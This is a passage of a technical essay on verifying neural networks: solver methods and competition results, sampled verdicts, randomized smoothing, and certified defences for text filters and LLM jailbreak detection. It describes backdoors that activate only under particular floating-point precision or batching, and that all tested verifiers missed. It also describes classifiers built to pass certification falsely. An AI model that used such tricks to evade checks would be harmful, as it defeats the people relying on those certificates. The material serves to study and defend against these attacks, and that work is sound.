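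Mixed-integer programming writes the split into the constraints. For the first neuron above, with $z=x_1+x_2$ and a switch $a$ that is either 0 or 1, they are

$$h_1\ge0,\quad h_1\ge z,\quad h_1\le2a,\quad h_1\le z+2(1-a).$$

With $a=1$ the constraints force $h_1=z$, and with $a=0$ they force $h_1=0$. If $a$ can be any value between 0 and 1, averaging the last two constraints gives $h_1\le\frac12z+1$, which is the linear relaxation again. General-purpose optimization software can then split the problem into the cases $a=0$ and $a=1$.

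α,β-CROWN, the usual winner of recent competitions, works out linear relaxations backwards from the output to the input, for many cases at once on a GPU. The α stands for slopes that it can tune. A ReLU whose input can have either sign lies above the line $\alpha z$ for any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and the solver adjusts these slopes by gradient ascent until the bound is as tight as possible. The β stands for multipliers that bring the condition of each split, such as $x_1+x_2\ge0$, into the bound. For smaller networks it also uses mixed-integer programming.

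### How hard the problem is

Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks. A claimed failure is easy to check, but finding one is as hard as any other problem whose answers are easy to check. One such problem is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "$a$ or $b$ or not $c$".

A ReLU network can encode such a list, with 1 for true and 0 for false. $\mathrm{ReLU}(c-a-b)$ is 1 if the example clause is false and 0 if it is true, so the network can count the false clauses with one neuron per clause. Inputs could also take values between 0 and 1, but further neurons can rule these out because $x-\mathrm{ReLU}(2x-1)$ is zero only at 0 and 1. The property "no permitted input makes every clause true" then fails exactly when the formula has a solution, so a fast solver for all ReLU networks would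 also solve 3-SAT quickly.

NP-completeness describes how hard the hardest cases become as they grow, so small cases can still be easy. In the 2026 solver competition, four of the tools solved all 100 networks built from random formulas with up to 100 variables.

Until recently, the Exponential Time Hypothesis gave a stronger reason for pessimism. It states that 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables. Because the encoding adds only a few neurons per variable and one per clause, this implied that every complete solver needs time exponential in the number of neurons on some networks. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis with a machine-checked proof, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as Lance Fortnow described in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Lower bounds that assumed the hypothesis are therefore no longer supported.

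The refutation doesn't provide a faster solver for networks. Translating a network into a 3-SAT formula makes the problem much larger, so an algorithm that is slightly faster than exponential on the formula can still be slower than branch and bound on the network. Verification also remains NP-complete, and it is still unknown whether NP-complete problems have polynomial-time algorithms (the P versus NP question).

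### The 2026 competition

The organizers of VNN-COMP 2026 ranked 13 tools on 3,373 problems in the main track. A correct answer earned 10 points and an incorrect one cost 150. They scaled the scores so that the best tool on each of the 24 benchmarks got 100, for a maximum of 2,400. These are some of the results that Ladner and colleagues report:

| Tool | Score | Properties reported to hold | Failures found | Wrong or unsupported answers |
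|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |
| SobolBox | 450.8 | 204 | 355 | 2 |

α,β-CROWN settled about 94 percent of the problems. Vibecheck, in second place, is largely the work of an AI coding agent. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code.

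SuperSimple is a deliberately basic entry that runs a PGD attack and then a linear relaxation, without ever splitting the problem into subproblems. It found 85 percent as many failures as the winner but only 27 percent as many proofs. So a simple attack finds most of the failures in these benchmarks, and more complex methods are mainly needed for the proofs.

Three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems, with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. The property holds in 139 of the problems and fails in 47. In 2017, some of the same problems took days, and some never finished.

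The networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million, but size is a poor predictor of difficulty. One benchmark includes image generators with up to 68 million parameters, but each takes only five numbers as input, and the specifications restrict those to small ranges. The two leading tools, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, settled 20 of its 21 problems. On a benchmark of ordinary seven-layer image classifiers, α,β-CROWN settled only 38 of 60 problems and Vibecheck 33.

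Those classifiers come from certified training, which adjusts a network so that a solver can bound its output tightly. Before the competition, the benchmark's proposer, Konstantin Kaulen, ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The solver ran out of time on 2,994 of the 60,000 checks. The table shows the four CIFAR-10 networks. Its first column gives the largest allowed change to each pixel value, on a scale of 0 to 255.

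| Allowed change | Network | Correct on unchanged images | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| 2 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| 8 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| 8 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |

The results for changes of up to 2 can't show whether the standard network or the wide one is more robust, because some images timed out. The standard network seems more robust, but if every timed-out image were robust, the wide network would be robust on 74.61 percent of images and the standard network on 72.62 percent.

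At a change of 8, the best certified accuracy in the table is 35.49 percent, less than half the 73.71 percent robust accuracy of the best classifier on RobustBench. Some of the difference exists because certified training lowers accuracy, and some may be failures of the RobustBench classifier that attacks missed.

All of these problems concern single outputs, but solvers can also check a controller together with the system it steers. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a friendly competition in which four tools tried 12 such problems. One concerns VerticalCAS, a relative of ACAS Xu that uses nine networks of 100 neurons each to issue climb and descent advisories once a second. The property covers a whole encounter, in which the aircraft must never come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other. This is much closer to what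 passengers care about than any of the ten ACAS Xu properties. Each step begins from the range of positions that the previous step allows, so any overestimate of that range builds up over time.

### Language models

Sasaki and colleagues say these methods still can't handle very large networks. The models in the competition most similar to GPT-style models are two vision transformers, which use the same attention mechanism to classify small photographs. They have two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, and their developers replaced one standard component to make them easier to verify. Even so, the developers limited the allowed change in pixel values to 1 on the scale of 0 to 255.

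Another benchmark covers text. It starts with sentences, such as users' questions about whether a chatbot is human. Software and a language model reword each sentence, and a separate network turns each version into 30 numbers. The smallest box around all the versions of one sentence is the set to check, and the property holds if a small classifier gives every point in the box the right label. Of 1,080 such properties, 418 hold and 662 fail.

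A proof here covers the small classifier but not the network that turns sentences into numbers. The box also contains points that no sentence produces, so a failure may not correspond to any real text. A rewording that the proposers never generated may fall outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply.

Work on larger models has begun. Ladner and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Duong, Le and Nguyen, *ZonoGPT*, subtitled "Towards an abstract domain for verifying large GPT models". An abstract domain is a family of shapes, such as boxes, that a solver uses to enclose all the values a layer can produce. Even a solver that could handle a full-sized model could not prove anything about refusals without a formal definition of harmful help.

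### "Holds" verdicts without a proof

SobolBox uses only the network's inputs and outputs. It runs the network on points from a Sobol sequence, which spreads them evenly over the input set, and then uses optimization to search for the highest and lowest outputs. If the resulting range includes no failure, it reports that the property holds. This is attack search with a different rule for reporting the result. The true range can be wider than the range found, and the tool's own description calls these verdicts "high-confidence but unsound". The zero-failure bound doesn't supply a confidence level either, because the points aren't random.

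*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 55 wrong or unsupported answers from SobolBox under one rule and 437 under another. The first rule required a counterexample to violate the property with no tolerance when the organizers ran it. The second allowed a tolerance of one millionth, because rounding made some counterexamples work on one machine but not on another.

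The tolerance can also change the correct answer, because a property that holds exactly may fail once its limits are relaxed by a millionth. Under the second rule, PyRAT's wrong answers also rose from 0 to 2 and NNV's from 0 to 19. Some of SobolBox's 382 additional errors may therefore have been correct answers.

For 2026, the organizers decided that only an exact counterexample can refute another tool's "holds" verdict. SobolBox had only two wrong answers that year, both on the image generators. This doesn't show that its method became more reliable, because the benchmarks had changed and SobolBox gave fewer "holds" verdicts that survived, 204 compared with 1,122 under the exact rule in 2025.

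The organizers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so they mark a "holds" verdict as wrong only if another tool provides a valid counterexample. A wrong verdict that nobody refutes earns 10 points. On the image generators, SobolBox got credit for nine "holds" verdicts, though no other tool proved more than eight. The extra verdict may be right, but the results don't confirm it. The ACAS Xu results are better evidence, because sound solvers settled every problem there and all 115 of SobolBox's "holds" verdicts were correct. Those problems have only five inputs, few enough for a well-spread set of points and some optimization to work well.

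Errors are most likely to go unnoticed on hard problems, where attacks fail and solvers run out of time. The SoundnessBench benchmark tests for such errors by planting counterexamples that are hard to find with PGD. On the benchmark's 60 problems, NeuralSAT gave eight wrong or unsupported answers and α,β-CROWN gave one, its only such answer in the competition.

For networks too large for its exact methods, NNV has a mode based on conformal prediction, which gives a probabilistic guarantee instead of a proof. The competition scores both the same way, so a reader can't tell from the "holds" column which entries were proved.

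### Sampling inside a solver

PT-LiRPA, the method by Marzari and colleagues, uses sampling to estimate the range of each neuron's input, which a linear relaxation needs to bound the network's output. Proven ranges are often much too wide, so PT-LiRPA runs the network on random inputs from the region and uses the lowest and highest values recorded at each neuron. In their four-neuron example, 10,000 samples raised the lower bound on the output from −42 to −34.4, close to the true minimum of −33.

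The sampled ranges are never wider than the true ones, so the final bound can be wrong. The basic theorem guarantees only that, with a chosen confidence, the bound holds for a chosen fraction of the region. A tester can get this kind of probability claim under a uniform distribution much more simply by running the whole network on random samples. For a network with 1,000 neurons, a fraction of 99.9 percent and a confidence of 95 percent, the theorem requires nearly ten billion samples. The zero-failure bound requires only 2,995 runs without a failure to support the same claim about the property.

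The theorem's sample size is also too small for its guarantee, because it comes from a formula for one end of a range, while the method needs both ends. For a single neuron, 2,995 samples give 95 percent confidence that at most 0.1 percent of inputs fall below the lowest sampled value, but only 80 percent confidence that at most 0.1 percent fall outside the whole sampled range.

A stronger version widens each range by an estimate of how far the true extreme lies beyond the sampled one, aiming to cover every input in the region with high probability. Like the CLEVER score, it uses extreme-value theory and has the weakness of assuming that the sampled values reveal the shape of the tail. Even in the four-neuron example, applying the correction directly to the output gave an upper limit of 18.83, just below the true maximum of 18.9. Marzari and colleagues use this result to argue for combining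 the samples with a relaxation, whose slack can absorb such errors.

In reported results, PT-LiRPA certified perturbations up to 3.62 times as large as worst-case methods did, at a confidence of at least 99 percent. It also gave answers on competition problems that solvers had left open. These answers are useful estimates of where a slow solver might eventually succeed, but they shouldn't count towards certified accuracy, because an adversary can search for the inputs that the samples missed.

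### Proofs that fail in use

A proof that is correct for a network may not hold for the program that runs it, because solvers are meant to work with exact real numbers, while computers round after every step. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, $2^{24}+1-2^{24}$ comes to 0, because the computer can't store $2^{24}+1$ and rounds it to $2^{24}$. In 64-bit arithmetic the answer is 1. The order of operations also matters, since $2^{24}-2^{24}+1$ is 1 in both.

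Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, turned this into an attack. They added a neuron that computes such a sum to a classifier of handwritten digits, and wired it so that one result leaves the classifier's answers unchanged and the other changes them. One of these networks had an accuracy of 98.11 percent in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11 percent in 32-bit arithmetic. They tested eight verifiers in ten configurations, each on a network whose backdoor activates in the precision the verifier doesn't use, and all ten missed it.

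The behavior of other versions depends on the order in which the computer adds numbers, which varies with the hardware, the software and the number of images processed together. On the same GPU, one network was 0.11 percent accurate on single images and 98.11 percent accurate in batches of ten. All eight verifiers detected the problem in that network. Four missed the problem in a second network, even though it occurred in one of the test environments. All eight missed the problem in a third, but it did not occur in any of the test environments.

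A proof in exact arithmetic wouldn't help, because the deployed program doesn't use exact arithmetic. Szász and colleagues expect that a verifier will have to match the deployed system's precision, rounding and order of operations exactly. That is realistic for a fixed aircraft computer but much harder for a service that spreads its work over many GPUs.

Sampling works better here because a few dozen random images, run on the deployed system with its usual settings, would expose a network that gets nearly everything wrong. Running the same images on the developer's machine might not reveal the problem. In a network that nobody has tampered with, rounding usually shifts the scores only slightly, so a proof with a wide margin is much less fragile than one that barely succeeds.

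Verifying the program itself would close the gap, but the tools aren't ready. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) ran eight general software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code. On average, the tools gave the right verdict on 11 percent and the wrong one on 3 percent, so about one in five of the verdicts they gave was wrong. Some of the properties are simple but tricky to check. For example, in exact arithmetic the function $x/(1+|x|)$ never decreases as $x$ grows, but in 32-bit arithmetic it gives 0.9375 at 15 and slightly less at 15.000003.

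Solvers also have bugs. Szász and colleagues describe an earlier attack that exploits rounding errors in the optimization software that some verifiers use. In the 2026 competition, a late bug in a tool called Agate produced invalid counterexamples, and the organizers counted 955 wrong or unsupported answers. Invalid counterexamples are easy to catch because anyone can run the network on them. If a bug makes a solver skip a case, however, the solver outputs only "holds", and there is no counterexample to test.

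The set $S$ can also be too small to matter. In one competition benchmark, a robot's camera moves slightly while pointed at an object. The leading tools proved 93 of the benchmark's 100 properties, but the movements are only around a hundredth of a millimetre or a four-thousandth of a degree. Similarly, a proof that the label stays the same when pixel values move by up to 2 steps out of 255 doesn't cover a rotated photograph, a different camera or a sticker that an attacker puts on a road sign.

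### Proofs that someone else can check

One remedy for solver bugs is to make the solver record each step of its proof. For the two-neuron network, the record would list the split on $x_1+x_2$ and a short calculation for each case. When the neuron is on, for example, $y=2x_1+2$ and $x_1\le1$, so $y\le4$. A separate program, using exact fractions, has to check only that the cases cover every input and that the calculations are correct. It needs none of the solver's GPU code or rules for choosing splits, so it can be short enough for people to inspect closely.

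Developers of several solvers, including NeuralSAT, have published methods for producing such records. The records can be long, since every case that branch and bound closes needs its own calculation. Ladner and colleagues list requiring a proof for every "holds" verdict in the competition as a longer-term goal. Under that rule, verdicts from SobolBox or NNV's conformal mode would score no points, and neither would undetected errors. The proof would still apply only to the network as written in the competition's file format, so whoever deploys the network would have to show separately that the running program computes the same thing.

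## Randomized smoothing

A complete solver has to work through a network's arithmetic, so it cannot handle the largest classifiers. Randomized smoothing avoids this problem by changing the component. It replaces the answer of a base classifier $f$, which can be any classifier, with a vote of $f$'s answers on many noisy copies of the input. The vote shares change only gradually as the input moves, however erratic $f$ is. A large majority at one input therefore guarantees the same winner at every nearby input.

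### From a vote to a radius

The smoothed classifier $g$ returns the label that $f$ is most likely to give when Gaussian noise $z$, with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction, changes the input:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_{c}\;\Pr_{z\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I)}\big[f(x+z)=c\big].$$

Let $p_A$ be the winning label's share of the vote and $p_B$ the runner-up's. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that $g$ gives the same label for every change to $x$ shorter than

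$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big).$$

A standard normal variable falls below $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ with probability $p$. Since the runner-up can have at most $1-p_A$ of the vote, users normally work with the simpler radius $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. For $\sigma=0.5$ and a 99 percent majority, this radius is 1.16. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a change of length 1 could take one value from black to full brightness, or shift 1,000 values by 8/255 each.

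For the proof, fix a change $\delta$. It shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by $\delta$, so some regions become more likely and others less. The base classifier that loses the most votes gives other labels exactly where the shift raises the density most. The ratio of the new density to the old one depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of $\delta$, and it grows with that distance. The worst region is therefore everything beyond a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$, by an argument similar to the Neyman-Pearson lemma from hypothesis testing. To leave the winner a share of $p_A$, this boundary must lie $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ from $x$. After the shift, the winner still has at least

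$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\|\delta\|/\sigma\big)$$

of the vote, which is more than half as long as $\delta$ is shorter than the radius. In the example, a change of length 0.5 can cut the majority from 99 to 91 percent, and a change of 1.16 can cut it to 50.

The radius equals the distance that Ford and colleagues calculated from errors in noise by assuming a flat boundary. That distance is only an estimate for an ordinary classifier, but it is guaranteed for the vote because a flat boundary is the worst case. Cohen and colleagues also proved that no larger radius can be guaranteed from the vote shares alone.

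*Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of networks with built-in robustness, states the theorem as a limit on how fast $\Phi^{-1}$ of a label's vote share can change, which is $1/\sigma$ per unit of distance. The user sets this limit by choosing $\sigma$, whereas computing the CLEVER score requires estimating such a limit from samples.

The idea is slightly older than the theorem. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) treats an image as a database and its pixels as the records, and uses differential privacy to bound how far a permitted change to the image can move each label's average score. If the top label's lowest possible average score is above every other label's highest, no permitted change can alter the result. The paper's system, PixelDP, was the first certified defence to work on a large ImageNet network,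 but the radii it certified were much smaller than the theorem allows.

### Certifying one input

Nobody can calculate $p_A$ exactly for a large network, so the certification algorithm bounds it from samples. With the settings that Cohen and colleagues used, it works as follows:

1. Run $f$ on 100 noisy copies of the input and pick the most common label.
2. Run $f$ on 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many get that label.
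3. Compute the Clopper-Pearson lower bound on the label's true share, at 99.9 percent confidence.
4. If the bound is above one half, return the label and the radius $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\text{bound})$. Otherwise, abstain.

The first step has its own copies because the bound in the third is valid only for a label chosen before the draw.

If all 100,000 copies agree, the lower bound on the share is

$$0.001^{1/100{,}000}=0.99993,$$

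and the radius is $3.81\sigma$. No input can get a larger one with these settings, even if the base classifier gives the same label to everything. If 1,000 of the copies disagree, the radius drops to $2.29\sigma$. Extra samples raise the maximum slowly, from $3.20\sigma$ with 10,000 copies to $4.35\sigma$ with a million. Anyone who wants a much larger radius has to use more noise, which makes the images harder to recognize.

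### What the certificate covers

Sampled verification depends on where the inputs in use come from, but in randomized smoothing the defender generates the noise and knows its distribution exactly. The defender adds the noise after the adversary changes the input, so the change only shifts the distribution of noisy inputs by a limited distance. The theorem calculates the worst effect of that shift, so a certificate for one photograph needs no assumption about where the photograph came from. Certified accuracy over a test set combines these worst-case certificates with a sampled average, so it applies only to images like those in the set.

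The guarantee applies only to the vote. The base classifier may well fail on an input right next to $x$, and smoothing doesn't remove that failure, but it ensures that a small pocket of failures gets few votes. Smoothing therefore avoids the earlier problem of two components that no sample can tell apart, because two base classifiers that differ only in a tiny pocket produce almost the same votes. A user who deploys the base classifier alone to save time has no certificate.

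In use, a smaller vote is enough to pick the label. With 100 copies, Cohen and colleagues needed 0.15 seconds per ImageNet photograph and got 65 percent right. The procedure abstains when the vote is too close to call, which happened for 12 percent of photographs with 100 copies and 1 percent with 10,000. An adversary can force abstentions, because a change just inside the certified radius can leave the vote almost tied. The certificate rules out a different label but doesn't guarantee an answer, so a car that reads road signs this way needs a safe response to an abstention. Requiring the winner to keep 60 percent of the vote throughout the ball would make most forced abstentions avoidable and shorten each radius by only $0.25\sigma$.

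Each certificate also has up to a 0.1 percent chance of being false because of an unlucky draw. *LipNeXt* (2026), which presents networks with deterministic guarantees and up to a billion parameters, argues that even this rate makes smoothing unsuitable for security-critical uses, and that lowering it takes many more samples. The claim about samples seems too strong, because when all copies agree, doubling their number from 100,000 to 200,000 cuts the chance of a false certificate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million, with the same radius. The error rate of the small votes used to label images in deployment may matter more. If each vote has up to a 0.1 percent chance of returning the wrong label, an attacker who can resubmit an image with a nearly tied vote thousands of times may well get a wrong answer.

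### Denoising and certified accuracy

Most classifiers do badly on noisy images, and if the base classifier can't recognize the noisy copies, the majority vote over them isn't useful. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained their base classifier on noisy images. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) instead puts a denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier. The theorem still applies because it holds for any base classifier, including a denoiser followed by a classifier.

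Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used a diffusion model as the denoiser. Diffusion models generate images by removing noise in many small steps, so they have already learned to denoise at every noise level. Carlini and colleagues chose the step whose noise level matches $\sigma$ and used the model to estimate the clean image in a single pass. The usual many-step process produces sharper images, but it adds fresh noise at each step and tends to add details that belong to another class. Training on many noise levels also helped. At $\sigma=0.5$, a classifier correctly labeled 72.3 percent of CIFAR-10 images denoised by a standard diffusion model, compared with 60.1 percent of those denoised by a diffusion model trained only on that noise level.

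A one-step estimate still contains the part of the noise that the denoiser estimated wrongly, so the classifier receives images slightly different from those it was trained on. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, used steps like those of PGD to search for noise that the denoiser handles especially badly, and trained the classifier on the results. Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, trained a single network to denoise and classify in one pass.

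The table shows the percentage of ImageNet photographs that each method certified for changes up to a given length.

| Method | No change | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDP (Lecuyer and colleagues) | 33 | 16 | – | – | – |
| Cohen and colleagues | 67 | 49 | 37 | 29 | 19 |
| *Denoised Smoothing* | 60 | 33 | 14 | 6 | – |
| Carlini and colleagues | 82.8 | 71.1 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 29.5 |
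| Lei and colleagues | 77.4 | 64.0 | 51.2 | 40.0 | 32.6 |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 79 | 74 | 64 | 56 | 40 |

The last row has the highest certified accuracies, but it comes from only 100 photographs. The 95 percent confidence interval for the 74 percent figure runs from 64 to 82 percent, so the true accuracy may be no higher than the 71.1 percent that Carlini and colleagues measured on 1,000 photographs. The row is better evidence that the extra training helps, since a classifier trained on ordinary denoised images scored 68 percent on the same test.

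Each entry is also the best result over several noise levels, so no single classifier achieves a whole row, and a user has to choose one. Carlini and colleagues reached 71.1 percent with $\sigma=0.25$, but that classifier certifies no inputs at length 1.0. They reached 29.5 percent with $\sigma=1$, and that classifier certifies only 50 percent of inputs at length 0.5.

Choosing $\sigma$ separately for each image breaks the proof, because a slightly changed image could get a different $\sigma$ and therefore a different vote. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the certificate still holds if $\sigma$ is constant throughout the ball, and checked the proof in Lean. They use one smoothed classifier to choose $\sigma$ and certify that choice, then a second to choose the label. The final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii, and the chances of error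 add up.

On ImageNet, their method certified 60.6 percent at length 0.5, 48.0 percent at 1.0 and 33.6 percent at 1.5, well ahead of the earlier adaptive method they compared it with. But in their own table, a fixed $\sigma$ of 0.5 does slightly better at all three lengths, with 64.4, 52.4 and 34.8 percent. The adaptive method does better only at length 2.0, where the fixed $\sigma$ certifies nothing. So far, choosing the noise for each image gains little on ImageNet for a user who knows roughly what size of change matters.

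### The cost of a certificate

Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet photograph. At that speed, certifying the 50,000 photographs in the usual test set takes about 1,500 GPU-hours, according to *RRISE* (2026). Denoisers add more time. On one GPU, Lei and colleagues measured 3 minutes 52 seconds per photograph for the method of Carlini and colleagues with 10,000 copies, and 52 minutes for a version that denoises in several steps and repeats the process. Lei and colleagues' smaller network took 6 seconds for 10,000 copies and certified 62.6 percent of photographs at length 0.5.

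Several papers from 2026 try to avoid most of the sampling. *RRISE* trains a second network to predict the vote shares, then corrects its predictions with conformal prediction. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* also proposes substitutes that take less computation, with guarantees it calls marginal because they hold on average over inputs. Guarantees of this kind need the same-distribution assumption that smoothing had removed, and an adversary who chooses the starting image can look for one whose predicted radius is too large.

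*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) replaces sampling in the space of images with a calculation in the much smaller space of label probabilities. It reports speedups of up to 494 times on small devices such as a Raspberry Pi, and says that the formal guarantee still holds. Any such shortcut must use some knowledge of how the network responds to noise, which the original theorem doesn't need, so the shortcut's certificates are only as reliable as that knowledge.

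### Small changes to every pixel

The radius limits the total length of a change, while most attacks in earlier sections limit the change to each pixel value (the $\ell_\infty$ limit). If all $d$ values can change by up to $\epsilon$, the total length can reach $\epsilon\sqrt d$. For CIFAR-10, with 3,072 values, a limit of 2 steps out of 255 corresponds to a length of 0.43, and a limit of 8 steps to 1.74. An ImageNet photograph usually has 150,528 values, so 8 steps correspond to 12.2. With 100,000 copies, certifying that length would require a $\sigma$ of at least 3.2, more than three times the distance from black to white.

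Smoothing can therefore be compared with solvers. The best CIFAR-10 classifier of Carlini and colleagues has a certified accuracy of 65.5 percent at length 0.5, which covers every change of up to 2 steps per pixel value. The best result for that limit in Kaulen's tests of solver-friendly networks was 66.04 percent. The smoothed classifier also classified more unchanged images correctly, 91.2 percent compared with 83.54, although it had extra training data. For changes of up to 8 steps, the solver certified far more images, 35.49 percent compared with 8.83 percent at length 1.75 for the best smoothed classifier in Sun and colleagues' comparison.

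A different kind of noise can't solve this. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) proves that any noise that protects every base classifier against changes of up to $\epsilon$ per pixel value must have a standard deviation that grows like $\epsilon\sqrt d$ in almost every pixel. In large enough images, the noise obscures the picture. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) shows that, for a broad class of noise distributions, the dependence on $d$ is no better than with Gaussian noise.

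Cohen and colleagues partly answered worries about dimension by pointing out that higher-resolution images can tolerate more noise. If an image grows from 56 to 224 pixels on each side, 16 pixels cover the area that one did before. Averaging them cuts the noise to a quarter, so $\sigma$ can be four times as large, and so can the certified radius. Because $\sqrt d$ is also four times as large, higher resolution need not reduce the certified change per pixel value, but it doesn't increase it either.

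The barrier applies to methods that use only the vote share. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020), which proves a similar limit, suggests collecting more information about the base classifier. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023), a survey, found few attempts to do so. One of them, double sampling, also measures the vote share under a second noise distribution, which rules out some of the worst-case base classifiers.

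### False certificates from rounding

The theorem assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) constructs a classifier that exploits this rounding. It takes one number $x$, subtracts 210/255, adds it back, and checks whether the result is exactly $x$. In exact arithmetic it always is. On a computer, rounding can change the last digits, but this almost never happens if $x$ is the rounded sum of 210/255 and some noise. The noisy copies of 210/255 therefore all pass the check, while only 46 percent of the noisy copies of 0 do. The standard procedure certifies a radius of 1.26 around 210/255, although the label is different at 0, which is only 0.82 away.

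By combining such checks for every pixel, Voráček and Hein constructed a classifier with 100 percent certified accuracy at radius 3 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, sorted into two classes, even though each image has a failure within a distance of 1. A company could add such checks to a normal classifier and pass a certification test on images it knows in advance.

They also provided a fix, which destroys the tell-tale digits by rounding the noisy values to whole steps of 1/255 before they reach the classifier. The program draws these whole numbers of steps directly from random bits instead of adding Gaussian noise. If it reuses the same noise for all images, certifying a CIFAR-10 image takes 9.87 seconds instead of 9.82. The certified accuracies of ordinary classifiers hardly changed, so the published figures are probably close to right. Still, the fix adds so little time that there is little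 reason to leave the loophole open.

*Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reports rounding attacks on several kinds of certificate, including smoothing. The smoothing result is harder to interpret because the analysis did not separate false certificates caused by rounding from the small share that the method allows anyway.

The base classifier must also have no memory. Voráček and Hein describe one that returns one label for its first million calls and a different label after that. It would pass certification with every sample getting the same label, then change its answer regardless of the noise.

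### Text and language models

Adding Gaussian noise to a word does not produce another word, so smoothing for text needs a different kind of randomness. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) cites earlier methods that protect text classifiers against word substitutions, including one that masks words at random. The guarantee from masking takes a few lines to derive.

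Suppose a filter labels a prompt of 100 words as harmful or harmless, and each vote sees only 10 randomly chosen words. If an attacker replaces $r$ words, a vote can change only if at least one of them is visible. For $r=5$, the chance of that is

$$1-\binom{95}{10}\Big/\binom{100}{10}=41.6\%.$$

If "harmful" had 95 percent of the vote, replacing any five words would leave it with at least 53.4 percent, so the label could not change. With six words the guaranteed share falls to 47.2 percent, which is too low to certify the label. It is also hard for the filter to be right 95 percent of the time while seeing only a tenth of the prompt.

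Masking doesn't cover insertions, which move all the later words. *AdaptDel* (2025) instead deletes words at random, at a rate that can vary with the input. If a method deletes each word with probability $q$, it deletes all $r$ inserted words with probability $q^r$, and what remains looks like a noisy copy of the original prompt. To certify against 20 inserted words, $q^{20}$ has to be above one half even if the vote was unanimous. The method must then delete about 97 percent of the words and judge the prompt from the rest.

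A person rewording a request can change every word in it. A guarantee that covered such rewording would require masking or deleting every word, which would make harmful and harmless prompts look the same. Translating a request into another language or spreading it over several turns also takes it far outside the certified ball. These guarantees are more useful when something else limits the changes, for example when an attacker controls only one short field of a longer document.

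A language model's free-form answers have to be sorted into classes, such as "refused" and "complied", before smoothing can take a vote. SmoothLLM, described in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), makes several altered copies of a prompt and combines the model's responses to them. It reportedly improves robustness up to twentyfold with a single extra query, but this was measured against particular attacks, and an adaptive attacker may do better. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) aims for actual certificates and argues that the theory has to be rebuilt for discrete tokens.

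Models that take both images and text are easier to protect against changes to the image, because Gaussian noise still makes sense there. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) extends smoothing to these models and reports provable defence against attacks. It describes choosing a suitable distribution of noisy prompts as an open problem.

Even with a perfect noise distribution for text, an attacker could still choose the starting prompt. The certificate guarantees only that the label stays the same near that prompt, not that the label is right. If a cleverly worded harmful request gets a 99 percent vote of "harmless", smoothing certifies that wrong label for the request and for small variations of it.

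## Which safety properties can rest on sampling

The case against relying on a sampled bound where there is an adversary takes three steps:

1. A sampled bound limits how often a component fails on inputs from the same distribution as the test inputs.
2. An adversary takes inputs from somewhere else, by looking for failures and submitting them.
3. The bound therefore does not limit how often the component fails for an adversary.

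The first statement is a theorem, so only the second can be wrong. It assumes that somebody wants the component to fail, controls at least part of its input and can find an input that makes it fail. These assumptions hold for a spam filter but not for an app that identifies birds from photographs, because the people who choose the photographs want the right answer.

The argument also applies only to sampling inputs. A bound computed from noise that the defender samples, as in randomized smoothing, still holds against the adversary.

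### Attackers with limited budgets

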